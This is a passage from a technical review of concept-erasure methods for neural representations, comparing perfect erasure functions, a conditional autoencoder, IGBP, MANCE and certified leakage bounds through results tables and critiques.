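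With equal class distributions, the PEF reached the bound and leaked nothing about the concept. With unequal ones, it still leaked nothing but fell short of the bound, and Bayesian optimization improved its utility slightly. INLP, LEACE, and DCA (an algorithm that optimizes the privacy funnel directly) kept a lot of information, including much about the concept. FaRM and KRaM (see "Spreading out similar examples: rate-distortion erasure") removed the concept, but their outputs collapsed into a small region and lost most of their utility. The comparison favors the PEF because it relies on knowing the underlying probabilities, which the experimenters had assigned themselves.

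For real data, those probabilities have to be estimated. Chowdhury and colleagues used kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on every example and adds the bumps up. This method is unreliable in high dimensions, and their two data sets had 300 and 3,072 dimensions. Unlike a poor coupling, a poor density estimate can cause leakage, because the eraser then balances the classes' outputs for the wrong distributions.

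Chowdhury and colleagues erased gender from GloVe vectors, and religion from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large embeddings of the Jigsaw comments. They measured utility by how accurately a neural network could reconstruct the original vectors. In both cases, the PEF leaked much less than every other method, but its utility was only similar to that of FaRM, KRaM and DCA, whereas on synthetic data it had a large advantage. They suspect that the estimated distributions are the cause. When they trained a model to score the toxicity of the comments, the PEF made the scores depend least on religion, with a minimal increase in error.

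### When the input does not reveal the concept

The theory of PEFs assumes that the representation has finitely many possible values and that no value occurs in more than one class. Chowdhury and colleagues justify the first assumption by noting that English has finitely many words. This suits GloVe, which has one vector per word. But a new biography produces a vector outside the finite set, and the one-to-one map does not specify an output for it.

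When the classes are disjoint, the input reveals the concept with certainty, so the eraser can work out the class of every input and apply that class's own map, as QLEACE does with true labels. The GloVe words meet this condition because Ravfogel and colleagues computed the gender labels from the vectors. The BERT biographies nearly meet it, since probes identify gender from them with over 99% accuracy. Race in tweets does not meet it, because a short tweet could come from a writer of any race.

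Rassouli and Gündüz (2017), in *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation*, study the case where classes overlap. One of their examples has four possible inputs and a concept with two values:

| Input | Probability | Chance of concept value 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 25% | 80% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 40% |

Overall, the concept has value 1 in 46.25% of cases. Under perfect erasure, it must have value 1 with the same probability given any output, so each output has to mix inputs in the right proportions. For example, an output meets this condition if it comes from input 1 in 67.5% of cases and from input 2 in the rest. Rassouli and Gündüz prove that finding the best set of mixtures is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. The best set keeps 0.906 bits, which is less than H(X | Z), 1.306 bits.

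*Notes on Information-Theoretic Privacy* (2015) proves that no information about the input can survive perfect erasure when the input and the concept each have two values and depend on each other. Any output that carried information about the input would also change the probabilities of the concept's values. Rassouli and Gündüz prove the same for a single-number input and a concept that are jointly Gaussian and correlated. An eraser that also sees the concept can avoid this limit, as when Grünewälder and Khaleghi subtract a multiple of the concept, cZ, from the input X. When the input and the concept have finitely many values, some information can always survive if the input has more possible values than the concept. Chowdhury and colleagues assume this condition, but it does not determine how much information survives.

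### What a bit is worth

When mutual information is zero, no adversary can learn anything about the concept, which makes it a good measure of leakage. But it is a poor measure of how useful the information is, because it counts all bits equally, however hard they are to use.

In the four-point example, the eraser could instead pair −1 with 3, and 1 with −3. This map also hides the class and keeps one bit, so it scores as well as the first. But each output now comes from a positive number half of the time and a negative one the other half. If the downstream task depends on the sign, the first map preserves all the information it needs, while the second preserves none.

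The same freedom exists in larger data sets. If all the gendered GloVe words were equally likely, an eraser could reach the bound of 12.87 bits by pairing each male-biased word with a random female-biased one. *Uncle* might then share its output with *lipstick*, and a system that relied on similar words having similar vectors would fail. Simai and colleagues also note that invertible relabeling leaves mutual information unchanged. Their autoencoder reaches the same bound under different assumptions (see "Separating the concept with a conditional autoencoder").

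With continuous data, the score can be infinite. Rassouli and Gündüz consider a number that is uniform between 0 and 1 for one concept value and between 0 and 2 for the other. The digits after the decimal point are independent of the concept, so an eraser can release any number of them. Each digit adds 3.3 bits of utility, whether or not it is useful in practice. Neural network representations are also vectors of real numbers, so the value of H(X | Z) depends on how finely one rounds them.

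A different measure of utility can favor a different eraser. Rassouli and Gündüz also looked for the eraser whose output is closest to the original number in the example with four inputs:

| Eraser chosen to | Information kept | Smallest mean squared error in recovering the input |
|---|---|---|
| maximize information | 0.906 bits | 0.325 |
| minimize squared error | 0.848 bits | 0.241 |

Squared error respects distances, which mutual information ignores, but a small distance can still matter a great deal to a particular task.

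Perfect erasure also limits accuracy on a known task, because predictions that are independent of the concept have the same distribution in the concept's two groups. If the groups are equally common, the error rate is at least half the total variation distance between their distributions of true answers. In the most skewed sample of tweets that Akbari and colleagues used, that distance is 60 percentage points, which gives the 70% limit on sentiment accuracy mentioned earlier. The same rule limits how accurately a classifier can predict occupation from a perfectly erased biography.

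*Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (2026) measures utility by how much information the output carries about a chosen task variable. A scrambled output scores well only if it still carries information about that variable, but someone has to choose the variable before erasure.

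## Separating the concept with a conditional autoencoder

The perfect erasure functions in the previous section require estimating each class's probability distribution, which is unreliable in hundreds of dimensions. Simai and colleagues aim for the same upper limit on surviving information, H(X | Z), by training an *autoencoder*. An encoder network turns an input into a code, and a decoder network rebuilds the input from the code and the concept label, as in the variational fair autoencoder of Louizos and colleagues.

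### How the autoencoder works

The encoder r turns a representation x into a code r(x) of 512 numbers, which is the erased representation. The decoder d takes the code and the concept value z and tries to rebuild x. Training minimizes the average over all examples of

‖x − d(r(x), z)‖²

plus λ · HSIC(r(X), Z), the kernel measure of dependence that Obliviator also minimizes. The weight λ is 5 for the main results on all three benchmarks. Like Obliviator, the encoder rescales every code to the same length, so that shrinking the codes cannot lower the HSIC.

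Both networks train together, without an adversary or task labels. Once trained, the encoder doesn't need concept labels for new inputs. On the BERT biographies, 500 passes through the data took about 9 minutes, while 15 rounds of unsupervised Obliviator took 25 minutes.

If the decoder can rebuild x exactly from the code and the label, the code must contain every detail of x that the label doesn't supply. On the two rings, for example, the label gives a point's radius, so the code only needs to contain its angle. Without the angle, no decoder could rebuild the point.

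Mutual information makes this precise. If the code is independent of the concept, then

I(r(X); X) = H(X | Z) − H(X | r(X), Z).

The last term is the uncertainty about x that remains given both the code and the label. H(X | Z) depends only on the data, so reducing the last term is the same as preserving more information. This equivalence does not hold for Obliviator's preservation terms.

### The theorem

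The theorem of Simai and colleagues makes three assumptions:

- The input is X = f(U, Z), where f is one-to-one and U is a *remainder* that is independent of the concept.
- Reconstruction is perfect, so d(r(X), Z) = X.
- The code r(X) is independent of Z in the whole population, not just in the training sample.

For variables with discrete values, it follows that

I(r(X); X) = H(X | Z) = H(U),

and that no other deterministic encoder whose output is independent of the concept keeps more information.

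The proof starts from the equation for I(r(X); X) above, which uses the independence of the code. Perfect reconstruction makes the last term zero, which leaves H(X | Z). Within one concept value, X and U determine each other because f is one-to-one, so they have the same entropy. U is independent of the concept, so this entropy is H(U) for every concept value.

The theorem proves only that the code retains as much information as possible. It assumes that the code is independent of the concept, and this independence protects against every adversary. Shaham, Katz and colleagues had already proved a similar result for a different purpose in *Discovery of Single Independent Latent Variable* (2021). In one application, they recover a fetus's heartbeat from a recording of the mother's abdomen, using the mother's heartbeat as the known label.

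The theorem also does not show that training reaches these conditions, as Simai and colleagues acknowledge. The loss is not convex, it balances two competing goals, and it estimates dependence from finite batches.

A second result covers imperfect reconstruction. Suppose the mean squared reconstruction error is at most ε. Suppose also that two inputs with the same concept value have remainders at most L times as far apart as the inputs themselves. The code and the label then determine the remainder with a mean squared error of at most L²ε. If the remainder has k possible values, each at least Δ from the others, guessing the nearest one fails with probability at most

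δ = 4L²ε / Δ².

As long as δ is no larger than 1 − 1/k, the information preserved is at least

H(U) − h(δ) − δ · log₂(k − 1),

where h(δ) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability δ. For example, with L = 1, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the guess is wrong at most 4% of the time. If the remainder has four equally likely values, at least 1.69 of its 2 bits survive.

Nobody knows L for BERT's representations, so the bound can't be computed for the biographies. The bound also covers only preservation, so a code that copied the input would satisfy it perfectly. There is no matching bound on leakage.

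### What the independent remainder can contain

A code that contains no information about gender cannot fully specify a person's occupation, because the two are correlated. The decoder can recover occupation from the code and the gender label together, but a recruiter's system that receives only the code has less information about occupation.

When X has finitely many values, assuming that a remainder exists is restrictive. Each point f(u, z) has the same probability within its class as u has overall, so every class must have the same list of probabilities. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* builds its one-to-one erasers under this condition.

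For continuous data, the assumption is much weaker. If the input is a single number that reveals its class, its percentile within the class can serve as the remainder. The percentile is independent of the class, and together they determine the number. Other remainders also satisfy the theorem, such as the percentile with its order reversed in one class, but remainders may differ greatly in how useful they are for a given task.

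An ideal autoencoder is also impossible if even one tweet makes one race more likely but not certain, and tweets do not reveal race with certainty. Suppose the same tweet occurs in both groups. The code and the race label together identify the tweet, so within each group the code is exactly as common as the tweet. If the code is independent of race, it is equally common in both groups, so the tweet must be too.

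Simai and colleagues simulated a remainder that was related to the concept. The remainder consisted of three normally distributed numbers, and the concept had four equally common values. They varied how strongly the concept depended on the first number, from not at all to completely. A neural network probe for the concept stayed at the chance level of 25% throughout. The other two numbers remained almost perfectly predictable from the code. The first became gradually harder to predict as the dependence increased, but most of the information about it survived at moderate levels.

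This supports their claim that performance declines gradually, but it is a weaker test of the theorem than it seems. The simulated inputs always revealed the concept, so the first number's percentile within its class would still have been an independent remainder. The simulation therefore measures how much performance someone loses without the label.

Independence protects against an adversary who sees only the code, but not necessarily against one who also knows a person's task value. He and colleagues consider a binary task and a binary concept that are associated. They prove that if a representation is independent of the concept but still carries information about the task, it must reveal something about the concept among people with the same task value.

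In the hospital data, 88% of X-rays with a chest tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. If a score revealed the diagnosis and nothing more about the tube, high scores would be far more common among patients with tubes, so the score would depend on the tube. To be independent of the tube, the score has to differ between patients with and without tubes who have the same diagnosis. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can then use the score to help infer whether a patient has a tube.

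### Results

On BERT representations of the biographies, the autoencoder reduced gender accuracy to about 56% and kept occupation accuracy at about 74%. Occupation accuracy was 56% with unsupervised Obliviator and 61% with the supervised variant. Men make up 53.7% of the biographies in their data, so about two points of gender leakage remain, although Simai and colleagues describe 56% gender accuracy as roughly chance.

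| Model | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy, autoencoder | Occupation accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56% and 61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |
| DeepSeek-LLM (7B) | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |

The advantage holds for all four models, although the Llama comparison is made where considerable gender information remains. The DeepSeek figures for Obliviator are hard to reconcile with the mild loss of occupation accuracy that Akbari and colleagues reported for the supervised variant. Accuracy before erasure was about 85%, so even 70% is a large drop.

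With λ = 5, gender accuracy on BERT fell to 54.7% and occupation accuracy to 72.3%. MUtE, which Simai and colleagues did not test, had reached 53.2% and 70.2%, measured with a weaker probe. The autoencoder's lead over the best earlier methods may therefore be smaller than its lead over Obliviator.

For every method, Simai and colleagues trained five versions and reported the one with the best balance of utility and leakage. This makes all the results somewhat optimistic. Their main probe was a network with five hidden layers, which they trained three times, keeping the highest accuracy. They also tried other probes on the codes:

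| Data set (erased concept) | Chance | Four-layer network | Gaussian SVM | Nearest neighbors | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios (gender) | 53.7% | 55.6% | 54.3% | 56.8% | 73–75% |
| Dial-Mention (race) | 50.1% | 52.9% | 56.0% | 57.3% | 69–71% |
| Dial-Sentiment (race) | 63.1% | 64.1% | 63.8% | 62.4% | 62–67% |

On Dial-Mention, the nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels each tweet according to the most similar codes, measured 4.4 points more leakage than the network did. Neural network probes alone may therefore understate the leakage on this data set.

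A *permutation test* checks for dependence without training a classifier. It computes the HSIC between the codes and the race labels of held-out tweets, then shuffles the labels 500 times, recomputing the HSIC each time. It rejects independence if the value for the real labels exceeds a threshold that independent data would cross 5% of the time. Simai and colleagues ran the test on 20 separate samples of each size. For unedited BERT representations, it rejected independence every time, even in samples of only 1,000 tweets.

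For the autoencoder's codes, the test never rejected independence with samples of 1,000 tweets. It did so in 4 of 20 samples of 2,000 tweets from each Dial data set, and with 5,000 tweets, in 13 samples from Dial-Mention and 10 from Dial-Sentiment. The codes are therefore not independent of race, and the theorem's conditions do not hold exactly. But the remaining dependence is weak. On held-out tweets, the HSIC was at least 84 times lower than for unedited BERT on Dial-Mention and at least 67 times lower on Dial-Sentiment.

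### Steering

The decoder can change the concept instead of removing it. Decoding r(x) with a different value z′ gives d(r(x), z′), a version of the input with the new value. On the rings, if the code is the angle, decoding the code of the inner point (1, 0) with the outer label gives (3, 0).

The theorem's conditions don't guarantee that this works, because the same code may represent different angles in different classes. An encoder could add 90 degrees to the angle of every outer point, and the decoder could subtract it again. Reconstruction and independence would still be perfect, but decoding (1, 0) as an outer point would give (0, −3).

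Svirsky, Lindenbaum and Shaham (2025), in *Provable Speech Attributes Conversion via Latent Independence*, rule out such cases by assuming that no two values of the remainder are equally likely. They use the same kind of autoencoder to change the speaker or the emotion in a recording. Simai and colleagues assume more generally that any reshuffling of the remainder's values would change its distribution.

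A continuous remainder never meets this condition. For example, flipping the sign of a normal variable leaves its distribution unchanged. The guarantee of exact steering therefore does not cover neural network representations, but steering can still work. In the simulation, where the remainder was normal, the converted vectors had a mean squared error of 0.011 when the concept was independent of the remainder, compared with 1.53 for unchanged inputs. At full dependence, the error was 0.206.

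On BERT, a fixed gender classifier labeled 99.92% of women's biographies as men's after conversion, and a fixed occupation classifier was right for 78.20% of biographies. Shifting the women's mean to the men's gave almost identical figures, 99.97% and 78.18%, so the nonlinear method had little advantage in this test.

Simai and colleagues also used the autoencoder to make the language model Qwen2.5-7B produce less toxic text. At the mildest setting, the average toxicity score fell from 0.163 to 0.074, and the text was slightly more fluent than that of competing methods that reduced toxicity about as much. They added only the difference between the two decoded versions to the model's own vector, because replacing the whole vector with the autoencoder's output at every step made the text unusable.

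### Returning to the original space

Decoding every input with one fixed concept value, such as "male", produces vectors of the original size, which fit back into the language model, unlike Obliviator's output. MANCE++ also produces vectors that fit, by editing the original ones directly (see "Following a nonlinear probe with small local edits"). Because the concept value is fixed, the output depends on the person only through the code, so it cannot contain more information about gender than the code does. Decoding each person's code with their own label would restore the concept, and decoding with the opposite label would reveal it just as clearly.

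After Simai and colleagues decoded all the BERT biographies as male, a new classifier predicted occupation with 79.96% accuracy, compared with 80.53% for the original vectors. However, occupation classifiers reached only about 72–75% on codes from which gender could be predicted only at about chance level, and decoding cannot add information about occupation. The steering results most likely come from an autoencoder with a weaker independence penalty, which would leave more gender information in the code.

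In the Qwen experiment, too, a new probe could still identify the vectors from toxic prompts after conversion to "non-toxic", with 77.1% accuracy, compared with 86.8% before conversion and 50% by chance. Much of this leakage may come from the prompts' topics, which alone predict toxicity with 71.4% accuracy.

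## Following a nonlinear probe with small local edits

The conditional autoencoder replaces each representation with a new code, whereas another family of methods edits the original vector. These methods train a nonlinear probe for the concept, move every vector until the probe can no longer classify it, then train a new probe on the edited vectors and repeat. INLP runs the same loop with linear probes. The loop doesn't measure dependence between the vectors and the concept, so the result depends on how well the probes detect the concept.

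### Moving points to the decision boundary

Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, introduced iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP). Its probe is a neural network with one hidden layer that computes a score f(x), positive for one concept value and negative for the other. Where the score is zero, the probe gives each value a probability of 50%. IGBP moves each point toward this *decision boundary* in one step, replacing x with

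x − f(x) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖².

The gradient ∇f(x) points in the direction that raises the score fastest. For a linear score, the step ends exactly on the boundary and IGBP is the same as INLP. IGBP's network is linear within each of many small regions, so its step also reaches the boundary unless it crosses into another region.

The formula is a gradient step on half the squared score. Iskander and colleagues prefer this loss to cross-entropy, which gives the smallest updates to the points that reveal the concept most clearly. If the probe is 99% sure of a point, cross-entropy multiplies the gradient of the score by 0.01, while their loss multiplies it by the score itself, 4.6.

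On the two rings, a probe could use the score x₁² + x₂² − 5. One step then moves a point from radius r to radius (r² + 5)/2r, which takes the inner ring from 1 to 3 and the outer ring from 3 to 2.33. The inner points overshoot because the score is curved, and the rings remain perfectly separable. A second probe, with its boundary halfway between the new squared radii, moves the rings to 2.704 and 2.714, and a third brings them within a ten-millionth of each other. The rings never coincide exactly, but any realistic probe would soon fail to tell them apart.

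A new vector passes through the stored probes in order. The step doesn't use the concept label, so IGBP, unlike QLEACE, cannot add information about the concept.

Iskander and colleagues tested the edited vectors with different kinds of probes from the one IGBP uses. They used a Gaussian SVM for GloVe vectors and a network with two hidden layers of 512 units for the other data, which included DeepMoji representations of tweets.

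| Data and measure | Original | INLP | Kernelized game | IGBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe: gender | 100% | 94.4% | 96.2% | 69.9% |
| BERT biographies: gender | 99.3% | 95.8% | 97.4% | 69.7% |
| BERT biographies: occupation | 79.9% | 75.7% | 78.2% | 78.8% |
| Tweets: race | 75.7% | 62.3% | 73.6% | 56.5% |
| Tweets: sentiment | 73.9% | 69.6% | 72.9% | 72.9% |

IGBP removed far more gender information than the other methods with only a small loss of task accuracy, but about 16 points of gender leakage remained in the biographies. The stopping rule may explain some of this leakage. IGBP stops when a new probe of the kind it uses scores within 2 points of chance, or when task accuracy falls below 98% of its original value. Either the loop stopped early to protect occupation accuracy, or the larger probe found gender information that IGBP's smaller one had missed.

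Using larger probes inside the loop, with up to three hidden layers, did little more to narrow the gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognized their occupations. Iskander and colleagues list their method's dependence on the probe as a limitation.

### The manifold hypothesis

A gradient step can move a vector to a point that no real input would produce, and damage other information in the vector. In July 2026, Avitan and colleagues introduced MANCE (manifold-aware concept erasure) to try to prevent this. They assume that the representations of natural inputs lie near a *manifold*, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Their *manifold constraint hypothesis* is that, among edits with the same effect on the erased concept, those that stay on the manifold preserve other concepts better.

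The rings show how restricting edits to the manifold can prevent erasure. Near the point (3, 0), natural points vary along the outer circle, but the gradient of a probe for the concept points toward or away from the origin. The gradient has no component along the circle, and no edit along the manifold can bring the two rings together. When classes occupy separate pieces of a manifold, merging them requires edits that cross the gap between the pieces.

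### One round of MANCE

In each round, MANCE edits every vector x separately:

1. It finds the nearest neighbors of x's current position among the original, unedited vectors.
2. It finds the directions in which these neighbors vary most. It keeps as many directions as a statistical estimate of the manifold's dimension suggests, and at least eight.
3. It computes the gradient of the probe's score and keeps only the part that lies along those directions. It gives more weight to directions in which the neighbors are more spread out, and rescales the result to a vector û of length 1.
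4. It replaces x with x − λ(x·û)û, where λ is the smaller of 64 and 0.1ρ/|x·û|, and ρ is the average distance from x to its neighbors.

The limit of 64 rarely applies, so nearly every step covers exactly a tenth of the average distance to the neighbors. Over 60 rounds, a vector can move up to six times that distance. The allowed directions still reflect natural inputs after many edits because the neighbors always come from the unedited data. MANCE trains a new probe from scratch every eight rounds because erasing the most obvious signal can expose a weaker one.

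Unlike in IGBP, the sign of x·û decides which way a point moves. For a linear probe whose boundary passes through the origin, this sign matches the side of the boundary the point is on, so the point moves toward the boundary. With other probes, the sign may not match the side. On the rings, a probe based on the radius gives x·û the same sign everywhere, so the formula would move both rings inward even without the manifold constraint.

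Two variants remove simpler signals first. MANCE+ starts with LEACE, and MANCE++ starts with LEACE and CovMatch, the projection that removes the two directions in which the classes' variances differ most.

### The 119 settings

Avitan and colleagues used the same MANCE hyperparameters in 119 settings. Thirty-nine are the combinations of 13 language models (0.5 to 27 billion parameters) and three concepts on which they tested CovMatch. The other 80 use CLIP representations of celebrity photographs. Each of 40 facial attributes appears twice, once with its five least correlated attributes as controls and once with its five most correlated.

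Each method may lose at most a set amount of accuracy on the control task or attributes, with limits of 1, 3, 5 or 10 points. An iterative method produces a new set of vectors after every step, and Avitan and colleagues report the step within the limit whose leakage is closest to zero. A method's *coverage* is the number of settings in which at least one step stays within the limit. Average leakage includes only these settings, so a method can look better if it exceeds the limit in the hard ones.

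The table gives the results for the 39 language-model settings with a limit of 3 points. "At chance" means within half a point of chance.

| Method | Mean leakage (points) | Settings covered | Settings at chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 39 | 5 |
| INLP | 13.8 | 39 | 7 |
| MANCE++ without the manifold constraint | 9.8 | 30 | 11 |
| IGBP | 9.4 | 38 | 4 |
| LEACE with CovMatch | 8.9 | 38 | 16 |
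| Obliviator | 4.0 | 39 | 13 |
| MANCE | 2.0 | 39 | 20 |
| MANCE+ | 1.0 | 39 | 25 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 37 | 32 |

With a limit of 1 point, MANCE+ is arguably the best method. It leaves 1.4 points of leakage in 38 settings, compared with 1.6 points in 33 settings for MANCE++ and 4.3 points in all 39 for Obliviator. MANCE can also run after other erasers. Using it after IGBP cut the average absolute leakage from 11.5 to 0.9 points at the 3-point limit.

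The paper is inconsistent about Obliviator's coverage. The results above include Obliviator in all 39 settings, but a separate table on adding MANCE to earlier erasers includes it in only 13 at the same limit, with zero leakage. According to the accompanying text, Obliviator exceeds the limit in the harder settings. But in the setting-by-setting results, it stayed within the limit and still leaked in many hard settings, such as 24.6 points for gender in Mistral-7B, so 39 is more likely to be right. Obliviator reached chance in exactly 13 settings, so the other table may have counted only those. If so, Avitan and colleagues' finding that MANCE does not improve on Obliviator's output covers only settings where there was nothing left to remove.

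MANCE is slow. On one model's gender data, MANCE++ took 475 seconds on a high-end GPU, compared with 24 for Obliviator, 20 for IGBP and 4 for LEACE. Editing a new vector also requires searching the stored original vectors.

### Gender

Gender is the hardest of the three language-model concepts to erase because it correlates with occupation, the control task. MANCE++ brought the gender probe to chance in 3 of the 13 models when occupation accuracy could fall by at most 1 point, and in 12 when it could fall by up to 5. Obliviator did not bring the probe to chance in any model at either limit. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, MANCE++ left 21.5 points of leakage at the 1-point limit and 0.8 at the 3-point limit, so most of the erasure there required losing between 1 and 3 points of occupation accuracy.

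IGBP sometimes did better than Obliviator on gender. At the 3-point limit, it left 2.1 points in Llama-3.2-3B and 8.1 in Mistral-7B, compared with 15.8 and 24.6 for Obliviator. Obliviator may have done worse because the training sets were small, with less than 3% as many biographies as Akbari and colleagues used.

MANCE++ reduced occupation accuracy so little that its gender results are worth checking further. At the 5-point limit, occupation accuracy fell by an average of only 1.4 points, while gender accuracy averaged exactly chance, 53.9%. On BERT, the autoencoder lost about 6 points of occupation accuracy, and MUtE about 10, by the time gender accuracy was near chance. The smaller loss may be partly because the models differ and an occupation classifier trained on 7,200 biographies has less accuracy to lose. But MANCE++ may also have left gender information that the probe could not detect.

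### Faces

For photographs, the results depend heavily on which attributes serve as controls. At the 3-point limit with weakly correlated controls, MANCE++ covered all 40 attributes with no average leakage, while Obliviator covered 29. With strongly correlated controls, MANCE++ covered 34 with an average leakage of 2.6 points, while Obliviator covered 15 with none. LEACE covered 37 with an average leakage of 6.2 points.

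The attribute "male" shows the difference most clearly. MANCE++ removed it completely when the controls were attributes such as narrow eyes and blurriness, but left 37.3 points, the same as LEACE alone, when they were attributes such as lipstick and heavy makeup, even at the 5-point limit. A representation that still predicts lipstick well also predicts sex well, so no eraser could do much better. The measure of damage therefore covers only the controls that the experimenters chose, as Avitan and colleagues acknowledge.

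Many of the other attributes provide little evidence about nonlinear erasure. LEACE alone reached chance on 16 of the 40. Some attributes, such as baldness, are rare, so a probe that always answers "no" is nearly always right. The test set has only 300 images per setting.

### Does the manifold explain the gain?

The main evidence for the hypothesis comes from the version of MANCE++ without the manifold constraint. It left 9.8 points of leakage and exceeded the 3-point limit in 9 of 39 settings. Avitan and colleagues conclude that the constraint accounts for the gain.

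This comparison changes the step size as well as the constraint. MANCE++ chooses λ separately for each vector to give every step a suitable length, while the unconstrained version uses a single value, 29.31, the average from MANCE++. If it otherwise follows the same formula, it moves each vector by 29.31 times its component along the gradient. That component then points the other way and is about 28 times as large, so repeated steps in similar directions could quickly ruin a vector. The unconstrained loop also did no better than its starting point, LEACE with CovMatch, which leaves 8.9 points. A version with the full gradient and MANCE's step lengths would be a fairer test.

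The geometry does not clearly support the hypothesis either. Avitan and colleagues estimated the manifold's dimension at 34 to 53 for the sycophancy data and 365 to 461 for the gender data. They say the constraint should help less as this number approaches the dimension of the whole space. Yet MANCE++ gained most on gender, and LEACE and CovMatch had already almost erased sycophancy. A local basis of 400 directions also requires more than 400 neighbors, over 5% of the training set, so the neighborhoods would not be very local.

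### What the probe results can support

Avitan and colleagues describe their figures as measurements with a fixed type of probe and do not claim a guarantee. In their tests, a small network trained for 200 steps on a few thousand examples could not recover the concept.

They report the step closest to chance, apparently chosen using the same test examples as the final score. This selection makes the figures look better than they are. MANCE has 60 steps to choose from, while LEACE has one. A probe that fails to learn predicts the most common concept value for every example and scores exactly at chance, so one failed training run among 60 can produce a leakage of 0.0. The probe failed this way on gender in Gemma-3-12B after LEACE. Simai and colleagues instead keep the highest accuracy from several training runs.

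A strong probe can miss a concept if the edit only disguises it. Simai and colleagues tested this on vectors for toxic and non-toxic prompts. After they matched means and covariances, as Singh and colleagues proposed, a new probe detected toxicity with 71.3% accuracy. That map is invertible, and when an adversary undid it first, accuracy rose to 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for unedited vectors. Short steps like those of MANCE also need not merge points, so someone who knows the stored probes and vectors might partly reverse them. The section "What blocks a guarantee against arbitrary nonlinear adversaries" returns to this problem.

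### Two claims to the best result

Avitan et al. and Simai et al. both claim the best results in nonlinear erasure, and both treat Obliviator as the method to beat. The October 2026 paper on the autoencoder does not compare it with MANCE++ or IGBP, and no direct comparison appears to exist. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) compares seven erasers, including Obliviator, LEOPARD and KRaM, but not MANCE++ or the autoencoder.

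Obliviator is not a reliable baseline for an indirect comparison. In Pont and Garth's test, which measured leakage with a linear probe, it did no better than LEACE on the biographies. After erasure, a classifier's accuracy on its worst group was 58.2% with Obliviator and 59.5% with LEACE.

The two papers share only one model for gender erasure, Llama-3.2-1B. MANCE++ left 0.3 points of gender leakage at the 3-point limit. The autoencoder left about 9 points and lost about 2 points of occupation accuracy. This seems to favor MANCE++, but the papers used different amounts of data, different probes, and different ways of choosing which results to report. A fair test would run both methods on the same vectors and then apply the nearest-neighbor probe and permutation test that found leakage in the autoencoder's codes.

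## Certificates that hold for every downstream classifier

The leakage figures for MANCE++ and the autoencoder all come from trained adversaries. A trained adversary gives only a lower bound on how much information about the concept remains, as *TEMPER* (2026) points out for face-recognition embeddings.

A *certificate* is an upper limit, computed from data with a stated confidence such as 95%, that holds for every classifier. Most work on certificates comes from research on fair machine learning, where a data producer publishes representations for others to use.

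### The best possible adversary

Suppose a concept has two equally common values, A and B, and an eraser has finitely many possible outputs, called *cells*. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the probabilities of cell i in class A and class B. An adversary who sees cell i can do no better than guess the class in which that cell is more common, so the best possible accuracy is

½ Σᵢ max(aᵢ, bᵢ).

The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them. The averages add up to 1, which leaves

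best accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2, where TV = ½ Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|.

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. The set of cells that are more common in class A gives this largest difference. For continuous outputs, an integral replaces the sum.

If one concept value is more common than the other, the formula gives the best *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies on the two values. Leakage is then at most (1 − π) · TV, where π is the share of the more common value.

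The same distance, TV, is the largest demographic parity gap that a yes-or-no downstream classifier can have. The classifier outputs yes on some set of cells, and its gap is the difference between the two classes' probabilities of landing in that set. The gap equals TV when the classifier outputs yes exactly on the cells more common in class A. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) contained a guarantee of this kind for any classifier, and *Fair Representation* (2021) uses the distance to define how fair a representation is when future tasks are unknown.

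A measured gap is a lower bound on TV, which is why the fairness results for LEOPARD and MUtE could reveal leakage that the probes had missed. The MMD that LEOPARD minimizes is also a largest difference, but only over smooth functions, so a small MMD does not guarantee a small TV.

### Three cells

Let an eraser have three cells, with these probabilities:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
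| Class A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Class B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Difference | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The distance is ½ · (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.10, so accuracy can be at most 55%. The best adversary predicts A in cell 1 and B elsewhere, which is correct for 50% of class A and 60% of class B.

In practice, the producer has to estimate the cell probabilities from a sample. Six sets of cells are neither empty nor complete, and TV is the largest difference over these six events. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of bounded values can stray from its expected value. With n examples from each class, the chance that the true difference for one event exceeds the estimate by t or more is at most exp(−nt²). For all six events together, the chance is at most 6 · exp(−nt²). Setting this to 5% gives a margin of t = √(ln 120 / n). If the estimates come out exactly as in the table, the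 certificates are:

| Examples per class | Margin | Certified distance | Certified accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.069 | 0.169 | 58.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.022 | 0.122 | 56.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.007 | 0.107 | 55.3% |

The margin grows with the number of cells, because k cells form 2ᵏ − 2 such events. With 50 cells and 10,000 examples per class, the margin is 0.061. Once there are about one and a half times as many cells as examples per class, the margin exceeds 1 and the certificate is useless. An ordinary neural network maps nearly every input to a different output, so this method cannot certify it.

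### FARE: finitely many outputs

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović et al., 2022) restricts the encoder to a finite set of outputs to get a certificate that holds for the actual sample rather than on average over possible samples, assumes nothing about the data's distribution or the downstream classifier, and comes out below 1, the largest possible gap. Coarse outputs also help because a deterministic network with one-to-one layers keeps all the information about the protected attribute, as *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel et al., 2024) proves. The paper notes that this result does not apply to low-precision or clustered outputs.

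FARE's encoder is a decision tree that splits people by their features and gives everyone in the same leaf the same representation. In one tree trained on United States census data, one leaf contains everyone over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science. Training selects splits that separate the task labels while keeping the protected groups mixed within each leaf, and a parameter γ sets the balance between these two goals.

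The certificate then takes three steps:

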